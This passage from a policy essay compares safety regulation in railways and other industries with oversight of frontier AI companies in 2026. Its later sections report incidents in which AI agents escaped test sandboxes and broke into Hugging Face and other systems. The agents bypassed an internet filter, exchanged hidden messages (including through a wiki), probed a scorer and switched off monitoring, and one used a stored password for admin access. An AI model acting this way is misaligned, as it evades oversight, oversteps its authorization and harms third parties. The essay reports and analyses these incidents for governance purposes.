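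Systematic reviews offer cautious support for required safety management systems. *The Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Management System Interventions* (Robson et al., 2007) found that most studies of voluntary or compulsory workplace systems reported improvements. But the studies were few, varied and mostly weak, and the reviewers thought them insufficient to recommend for or against such systems. Matthew Thomas reached a similar view in a 2012 review for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau. Firms with well-implemented systems tended to have better safety records, but research could not establish which parts of a system were responsible. Management commitment and communication about safety seemed to matter, but both are hard to require by regulation.

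Required safety management systems are hard to evaluate, partly because railways and airlines have too few disasters to compare. A law also usually applies to a whole industry at once, which leaves no comparison group without a system. As with the profitable airlines, good management may explain both a firm's good system and its good record. Required systems could also help on average while doing nothing at the firms most likely to have an accident.

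### Lac-Mégantic

On the night of July 5, 2013, a Montreal, Maine and Atlantic Railway train carrying 72 tank cars of crude oil stopped on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. The engineer, its only crew member, set hand brakes on seven vehicles and left the lead locomotive running, which kept air pressure in another set of brakes. Canada's Transportation Safety Board later calculated that holding the train required hand brakes on at least 17 vehicles. The engineer's brake test did not reveal the shortage because he left the locomotives' air brakes on during it.

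The lead locomotive then caught fire, partly because of a poor repair some months earlier. Firefighters put out the flames and shut the engine down. With the engine off, air slowly leaked out of the brakes, and just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It ran more than seven miles downhill, reached 65 miles an hour and derailed in the center of Lac-Mégantic, where the burning oil killed 47 people.

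Canada made safety management systems compulsory for railways in 2001, and this company wrote the required documents in 2002. According to the Board, the company did not start using the system until 2010, and it still did not work properly in 2013. With a functioning system, the company would have looked for weaknesses in how crews secured trains on slopes, especially after it began to run trains with one person on board. Employees received little training on hand brakes, and managers did not reliably check how many brakes crews set.

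Transport Canada, the government department that oversees railways, knew that the company was a higher risk than most. Its inspectors had repeatedly found problems with how the company secured its trains. The company usually promised to fix them, and the department did not always check whether it had. The department first audited the company's management system in 2010, eight years after the company had written it, and did few audits afterwards. Canada's Auditor General reported later in 2013 that, over three years, the department had completed only about a quarter of the audits it considered necessary across the railways it oversees.

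The case shows how a management-based law can fail without anyone openly breaking it. An inspector who asked whether the railway had a written system would have been satisfied. To find the danger, an inspector had to count the hand brakes applied on a train parked at Nantes, then come back to see whether the number had changed. One accident can't show that compulsory systems fail in general, and larger Canadian railways had better ones.

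### Inspectors, auditors and penalties

This kind of inspection takes people who know the industry well. An inspector who can't judge a risk assessment will tend to check its format instead, which is a practical problem with the vague standards of good management that worried Coglianese and Lazer. A regulator that can't hire enough qualified inspectors may need private auditors, and Gujarat's experience suggests that the audited firm should neither choose nor pay them. An industry fund could pay for the audits, and the regulator could assign the auditors and recheck some of their work.

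Auditors' findings also have to have consequences for the firm before an accident occurs. The Montreal, Maine and Atlantic carried only $25 million of liability insurance and filed for bankruptcy about a month after the derailment. It could not have paid a large fine or judgment, so the threat of one gave its managers little reason to spend more on safety. The power to stop trains gives even a nearly bankrupt railway a reason to comply, because it needs to run them. In 2015 Canada began to require railways to hold an operating certificate, which the department can suspend. The department could also fine railways without prosecuting them, and a new law raised the insurance required of carriers of large amounts of oil to as much as 1 billion Canadian dollars.

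Under these arrangements, company culture and the law can support each other. An engineer who wants to report a bad repair can get support from the compliance office, which can turn to a regulator with the power to impose penalties that managers will notice. If any of these is missing, the engineer depends on the goodwill of whoever is in charge that year. Braithwaite's proposed duty to report overruled compliance decisions would add protection at the point where warnings usually stop, but few safety laws include it in full, and no good study has measured its effect.

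More audits alone may not be enough. In a 2021 follow-up, the Auditor General found that Transport Canada had become much more active in overseeing railways but still could not show whether its work had made their safety management systems more effective.

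## AI companies' own record: competition, money and spare capacity

The safety frameworks of frontier AI developers began as voluntary codes, much like the chemical industry's Responsible Care. Some laws now hold a company to the framework it publishes, but the company still writes it and can revise it. The companies also supply most of the evidence about their own behavior. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, before it first sold shares to the public, deserves somewhat more trust than a blog post because investors can sue over false statements in it.

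### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) requires extra safeguards once a model reaches a High or Critical level of a dangerous capability, such as hacking. When OpenAI announced the policy, it wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival.

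The reasoning is sound for some kinds of misuse. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a careless company's model, a careful company prevents little harm by refusing. But the argument doesn't apply to accidents, because losing control of an OpenAI system is no less harmful when a rival also controls its systems poorly. The last condition requires only that OpenAI remain more protective than its rival. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 90 percent of attempts at misuse and a rival's stopped 50 percent, OpenAI could drop to 60 percent and still meet it. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition. In August 2026 Axios reported, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that the company planned to revise its rules.

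Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect from February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the race model by Armstrong and his co-authors, the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, and the new policy comes close to making that a rule. Anthropic can argue that stopping alone would let less careful companies take the lead. But the commitment is weakest in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners.

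Anthropic had also changed an earlier promise, made in 2023, to define the safeguards for its fourth risk level before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the promised definition was missing. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that it had defined the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level, though not the detailed warning signs it had promised. Some of these changes may have been improvements, since Anthropic wrote the first policy before anyone had experience with such rules. It updated the policy again in August 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*.

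### What a delay would cost Anthropic

Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). More than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The same article reports the company's warning that safety precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. Anthropic also said that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its rivals (NDTV, *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*).

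These statements show that Anthropic sees a conflict between caution and sales, but they are a poor guide to how large the conflict is. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The 80 percent figure also exaggerates what a delay would cost, because many customers who switch to a new model would have kept paying for the old one if the new one had not come out.

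Unlike PG&E's households in the 1980s, those customers can switch suppliers. A software firm that uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, can send its work to OpenAI or Google, or use a model that anyone may download. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate that the best downloadable models trail the leading commercial ones by about four months. OpenAI cut its prices to a fifth of their previous level in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 percent in September.

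Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model arrived six weeks late and the company lost a tenth of its revenue during those weeks, it would lose roughly $0.8 billion, and much more if the customers who left never came back. But demand was growing fast enough to hide such a loss. Customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

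### Money that is already committed

Anthropic could easily pay for such a delay. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. A loss of $0.8 billion would be about 0.6 percent of those holdings. The share sale in November brought in another $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

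Whether this money is slack depends on how much of it the company has already committed. By the end of September, Financial Express reports, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is more than four times its June cash and the proceeds of the share sale combined, and about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Some of the contracts are conditional or can be canceled, and the payments are spread over many years. But Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic must pay at least $417 billion regardless of how its business does. Management told investors that the company must increase revenue rapidly to meet its commitments.

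Congress pays for an aircraft carrier's training at sea regardless of sales. Anthropic has enough cash to survive a long pause, but its contracts give it a reason to keep the pause short. Its ordinary operations also leave little money to spare, with an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter followed by an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

When an AI company postpones a training run, it can use the chips to serve customers or to study the safety of its existing models, so a pause doesn't necessarily leave expensive equipment idle. Safety researchers may not get the chips, however. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing anonymous sources familiar with the work, that the team had never received anything near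 that share and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests for much smaller amounts. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Outsiders had no better way to check the report, because OpenAI did not publish how it divided its computing power.

### Staff and testing time

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was moving more than 100 employees, including some senior technical leaders, to work on safety and security. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens, mainly from the teams that train its models and run them for customers. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, so the new group is about 2 percent of the staff. At Diablo Canyon, people whose job was to check and improve the quality of the work made up more than a tenth of the workforce. The comparison is incomplete because the 2 percent leaves out everyone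 who already worked on safety.

The transfers take experienced people away from building Anthropic's next model and suggest that the company had few people to spare. The controllers who gathered behind a busy colleague in a radar room were already in the building when traffic increased. Anthropic's arrangement looks more like the carrier's shadow units, but the Navy trains members of those units for their second job beforehand.

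In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" because Google's models were catching up, and ordered employees to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, with temporary transfers and daily calls. *AI Roundup 147*, a newsletter from that month, reports that the company delayed work on advertising, shopping tools and a personal assistant. The staff therefore came from other products, and the episode is not evidence that OpenAI cut safety work. But it does show how quickly a competitor's progress can change what an AI company's staff work on.

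Time before release is the most important kind of spare capacity for finding unexpected dangers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. One tester said some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That may be true, but automated tests check for dangers that somebody has already thought of.

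Companies have sometimes delayed releases for longer. *AI Roundup 147* mentions that Google released Gemini 3 Deep Think after delays for safety evaluations. Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*). Four months is a long time when, by Amodei's account, leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If he is right, the delay was a larger sacrifice than any of the pauses later that year.

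Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between finishing training on a model that advances the state of the art and using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the wait gives researchers time to examine the new model, and that they may use it for security and safety research in the meantime if they have found it safe for internal use.

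Amodei wants the law to require every company near the frontier to wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic is trying on its own. He calls the 14 days an experiment, so he may simply want to start small. But the gap is also what one would expect of the racing firm in the worked example, which could wait only under a rule that also bound its rival.

If AI speeds up AI research, companies that wait will fall further behind their rivals. According to thezvi, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used its models to build their successors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic admitted new models might then arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

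### The pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped work several times in 2026, which anyone who argues that competition always wins has to explain. OpenAI's first pause came after a July incident in which a group of its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Most of this work resumed after two weeks, but the company held back its largest planned run until August 28.

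On September 20 an agent in another OpenAI training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved outside tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards, but set no date.

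A few days later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. KTVU reported that OpenAI researchers had raised the concerns.

Anthropic had a similar problem during tests of hacking ability. An error left the test environment connected to the internet, and four models broke into real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access, and reached an individual's personal data. According to NDTV, the company then suspended some of its hacking tests before release and paused the riskier reinforcement learning tasks. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the pause in reinforcement learning tasks lasted several weeks.

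On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said the company wanted to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how closely its behavior follows human intentions. He said no incident had prompted the decision. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that the company also postponed the general release of some models, limited its own use of another, and would extend the training delay if it was not satisfied by January.

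| Measure | Length | Known cost | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Later training, though GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers on September 3 | The intrusion, which outside researchers investigated, but hardly the pause |
| OpenAI pauses tool use by its best models, September | Until OpenAI is confident in its safeguards | Lost training and research time | Very little |
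| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date | A new flagship model in October | That the model did not come out |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training tasks, August | Several weeks | Slower training, by an unknown amount | Very little |
| Anthropic delays pre-training | At least six weeks | A later next model | A statement in the prospectus, but not the dates |

Outsiders can see whether a company has released a model but not whether it has started training one. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Its writer still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Securities law, which exists to protect investors, thus gave outsiders some assurance about a safety measure. The 14-day wait has no such backing,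 and Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety and which as capability.

The delay does not seem to have left Anthropic with less to sell in the meantime. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and two more models on November 9. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made the news, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not show what investors thought of the delay.

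These pauses are limited evidence of lasting slack, because most of them followed an incident. Frederickson and La Porte's funding paradox would predict this, since organizations spend on safety most readily soon after a failure. Amodei denied that an incident caused the November delay, but his denial is compatible with this pattern. In September he had named the Hugging Face intrusion as one of the two things that convinced him the industry should slow down, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). A better test will be whether the hundred or more transferred employees are still working on safety after a year without incidents.

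The companies' own interests also explain part of their caution. Theft of its model weights would give a competitor Anthropic's most valuable product, and customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Like a reactor owner's work to prevent breakdowns, these pauses protected both revenue and safety. They are weaker evidence that companies would take precautions that protect only outsiders, such as checking whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

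The pauses may also have set the companies back less than they would have in a calmer year. KTVU lists intrusions by Google's and Meta's models as well as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so several competitors were dealing with the same problem at once. A company that carries on after an embarrassing failure may also face investigations and lose customers, which gives it more reason to pause.

None of this makes the pauses insincere. Anthropic disclosed its training delay just before it asked the public for money, when it had a reason to look fast, and OpenAI gave up the release of a flagship model. Infobae noted in September that the only step Anthropic promised to take without its rivals was to admit outside evaluators, but by the end of November it had postponed a major training run on its own. These decisions show that managers under competition have some freedom, as did the BP refinery leader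 who refused to make the full 25 percent cut, but they can't show how long managers will keep using it.

### Protection from shareholders

Some AI companies have tried to use their legal structure to protect themselves from commercial pressure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, in its case the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors may value the shares less because of this status. The status protects directors who choose safety over profit, but does little to oblige them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance, and they are the least likely to object if the company puts profit first.

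Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the seven founders together hold a single share carrying 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, while Google, Amazon and other strategic partners hold mostly nonvoting shares. Ordinary investors therefore can't outvote the founders to demand a faster release. But thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, and thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

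The arrangement depends heavily on a few founders who are also competing to develop AI. If the group has fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share disappears and the Trust's directors would have much more independence. Until then, the founders can protect a cautious decision from shareholders, but nobody else can easily force one on them.

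The closest test of such a structure came at OpenAI in November 2023. The nonprofit board that controlled the company had a duty to OpenAI's mission, not to investors. It dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The case shows that legal control of a company gives a board much less power when a competitor can hire the whole staff. The directors had not accused Altman of a particular safety failure, so the case can't show how a board would fare in a dispute about a dangerous model.

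Trusts and special shares address pressure from owners, but AI companies face other pressures too. PG&E's shareholders also wanted profits, but its customers and service territory were secure. Anthropic's founders could vote for a year's delay without outside approval, but its customers could switch to OpenAI or Google during that year.

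## Who oversees AI companies: laws, evaluators, employees and the press

Anthropic's founders can vote to delay a model for a year, but no American AI law yet lets an official order such a delay. The European Commission has the strongest official powers over frontier AI developers, but so far it has used them only to ask questions. Much of what outsiders know about the companies has come from journalists, employees and a few evaluators the companies chose to give access to.

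### What officials can demand

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Companies with the most advanced models must assess and reduce the risks, have outside experts test the models, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since August 2, 2026.

In the United States, binding rules come from the states. According to the lawyer Jonathan Tam, the federal government prefers voluntary safeguards, and Congress has passed none of the bills that would mandate audits. California, New York and Illinois have gone furthest, while Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

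| Overseer | What it can demand or inspect | How it can stop a release or punish | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents, answers, and access to models, including source code | Can request a restriction, withdrawal or recall, and fine up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Binding; used to request information |
| California | A published safety framework and reports of critical incidents | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Binding since January 2026 |
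| New York (RAISE Act) | A published framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Binding from January 2027 |
| Illinois | An independent audit of compliance every year | No penalty for a missed audit before 2028 | Audits begin in 2028 |
| US and UK testing institutes | Whatever the company agrees to | Nothing | Voluntary; both have tested models before release |
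| White House accord | Nothing; companies promise controls and outside audits | Nothing | Voluntary; signed September 2026 |

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission formally "requests" a recall, but it can fine a company that ignores the request.

### Questions from Brussels

The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough. Ayres and Braithwaite also advised starting with persuasion. Nobody knows yet whether AI companies believe that penalties will follow if persuasion fails.

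The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on August 24. It also opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after AI agents broke into outside systems in a series of incidents, a Commission spokesman said companies should "get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as an extreme measure, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

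In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over these incidents. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

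It is unclear how much pressure these requests put on the two companies. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out that the Commission can send a simple request or make a formal decision, and that it had not said which it sent them. In EU competition cases, a company risks a fine if it doesn't respond to a formal decision, but not if it doesn't respond to a simple request.

The Act may not cover the incidents. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Some lawyers therefore think the Commission has no authority over them. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

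Even if the official is right, this is a weak basis for preventing accidents. The Commission could act after a test environment failed, but it might have no say in how securely a company built it. A resident inspector at a nuclear plant, by contrast, can ask about a backup pump before anyone needs it.

The AI Office may also be too small. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organization Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. For comparison, Britain had about 245 rail regulators and accident investigators in 2006.

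### What a fine would cost

California's law requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, but the $1 million fine for breaking it is small compared with the companies' revenue. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. If it earned at that rate for a full year, the largest European fine would be about $2 billion, or eleven days of revenue.

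Suppose that a company's framework calls for six more weeks of testing, and that waiting would cost $0.8 billion, the rough estimate for Anthropic in the previous section. If the company releases the model early, California's fine hardly changes the calculation, even if the company is certain to be caught. A $2 billion fine makes waiting cheaper if the chance of paying it is above 40 percent. (The Act counts the previous financial year's revenue, so the maximum is lower for a company that is growing quickly.)

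A company may not need to break its safety framework, because California lets it change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Publication helps outsiders notice if the new version is weaker, but the state can't reject it, whereas a regulator could under Braithwaite's plan.

Illinois will add independent audits, which could reveal whether a company does what its framework requires. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that how well the audits do this will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors.

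### Tests and audits by consent

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute test models by agreement with the companies. Both tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the American center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker control computers the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. But neither institute can require a test or delay a release because of the results.

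On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four things:

1. Controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems.
3. Assessments by an independent outside auditor or evaluator.
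4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they reveal.

These are sensible steps, and a company that took them seriously would probably catch more of its own mistakes. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. The auditors' reports go to the company's own board, and the terms do not require sharing them with the government or the public. The board could ignore a report without breaking any law.

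Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with misuse, but he did not name the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which pursues companies that deceive consumers. The next day an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents, so it may learn more than the accord's auditors are allowed to publish.

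### Evaluators who work inside the companies

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has had the closest outside view of the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal tools, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Anthropic's employees are supposed to answer METR's questions, except on subjects that Anthropic considers too likely to leak, such as the design of its models.

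OpenAI said the same month that it had run a trial in which researchers from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models. This avoids the worst problem of the Gujarat auditors, who depended on fees from the factories they audited. But METR still needs the companies' permission to test their models, and an evaluator who fears losing access has a reason to soften its criticism, though nobody has shown that METR does this.

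The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades companies in its *AI Safety Index* and doesn't need their permission to do so. Anthropic got the best overall grade in the July 2025 edition, a C+. The graders relied on published documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so a company that writes well about safety may score higher than one that practices it without publicizing it. INPO's grades for nuclear plants were secret, but they were based on inspections and affected insurance premiums. There is little evidence that AI companies lose customers over a bad safety grade.

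### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees know more than any evaluator, but they can lose their jobs for sharing what they know. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI suspected a leak and began investigating after a September article about its Astra model, which reportedly used a design that made its reasoning harder for people to see. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of their chats on the messaging app Signal were set to disappear.

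The design matters for safety because many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this text for signs of misbehavior. The three safety researchers had argued inside OpenAI for keeping the reasoning readable. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company later disclosed two cases in which its models switched off monitoring systems during a task.

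OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. The researchers deny leaking. Korbak, one of the three, had been the company's main technical contact with METR during an investigation that summer. He said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that he was losing his job over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang said she worried employees would now be too afraid to tell auditors what was going on.

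Outsiders can't settle this dispute because OpenAI has not said what information the researchers allegedly passed on. A company has good reason to keep a valuable design from its competitors. But whether people can monitor a model depends partly on its design, so an evaluator may need the information the company most wants to protect. If staff don't know what they are allowed to share, their safest choice is to say less.

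California's law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents when they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company who can investigate or correct it. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by strong evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The law doesn't include nonprofit evaluators among these recipients, so it might protect the researchers' internal warnings but not their conversations with METR.

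In Neil Aiken's case at Diablo Canyon, the Labor Department did eventually examine the company's conduct. OpenAI's explanation has had no comparable public test.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. According to Hardwareluxx, an agent found an unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages to the test environment and used it to reach the internet. The agents then broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions and said that its customers' other models and data were unaffected.

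| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 9 | The attack begins during OpenAI's test |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| August 2 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| August 26 | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish reports |
| November 6 | The Commission sends OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about their incidents |

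The victim made the attack public four days before the company whose agents carried it out understood what had happened. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and *Fortune*'s August coverage give the dates.

METR's investigation then revealed that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed were isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Press accounts said the agents were looking for the answers to their test, but METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not stop similar attacks, because the agents would still try to study the scorer.

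METR could do this work only because OpenAI let it. The United States has no AI equivalent of the NTSB, which can demand records after a plane crash without the airline's consent. In July the European Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act. Tech Policy Press's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* quotes a European business association complaining of Europe's "silence".

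California's duty to report critical incidents was in force, but it probably did not cover the intrusion involving OpenAI. The law's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that the intrusion fell outside the definition because it hurt nobody. Computer crime laws probably don't apply either, because they usually punish intentional break-ins, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended one.

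A private lawsuit may force OpenAI to disclose more than any regulator has. Duball reports that a class action accuses the company of violating California's computer fraud law and argues that the agents' autonomy is no defense. If the case goes forward, a court could order OpenAI to hand over internal documents. *The New York Times* has already obtained some, and according to Duball, it reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before the attack and that executives had pushed for faster testing.

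Hugging Face, a technology company, could reconstruct the attack and had good reason to talk about it. Other victims may notice less. Fortune reported in September that OpenAI's agents had secretly used a German wiki as a message board, and that the company kept quiet about it for weeks. Punto Informatico lists Australian, European and American sites among the agents' targets. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

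Anthropic's experience supports her last point. After the Hugging Face attack, it reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three intrusions, some dating back to April. An inspector who checked 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 2 percent chance of finding at least one intrusion, and would have had to check about 29,000 for an even chance. Occasional visits are therefore a poor way to find such events. An overseer needs the right to search all of a company's records, probably with software that picks out the suspicious ones.

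### Access without authority

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the closest thing in the industry to a resident inspector. METR's staff can work on site, use internal tools and talk to employees every day. But they can't delay anything, and Anthropic can withdraw their access. A resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant could delay a restart, and the plant's operator could not ask him to leave for asking unwelcome questions.

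The Commission has legal authority but nobody inside the companies. Article 92 of the AI Act could combine authority with access, because it lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. These experts would not depend on the company's invitation. Draft rules would let the Commission inspect the model's weights and the computers that run it, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. By early December, the Commission had publicly reported only requests for information.

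The AI industry has no public docket like the one for nuclear power. Anyone can read the companies' safety frameworks and the reports they publish with new models, but California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymized summaries of them. Most American nuclear event reports are public, and a citizens' group like Mothers for Peace can cite them in a hearing. AI companies don't need a license to train or release a model, so there is no hearing where such a group could object, cross-examine the company's experts or force a ruling.

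## Proposals for AI: company culture alone or binding rules behind it

Since AI companies don't need anyone's permission to train a model, safety depends mostly on how their managers and engineers behave. Some writers want to improve that behavior by teaching the companies the habits of high-reliability organizations. Others, including the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, now want limits that apply to every company.

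### Borrowing the habits of reliable organizations

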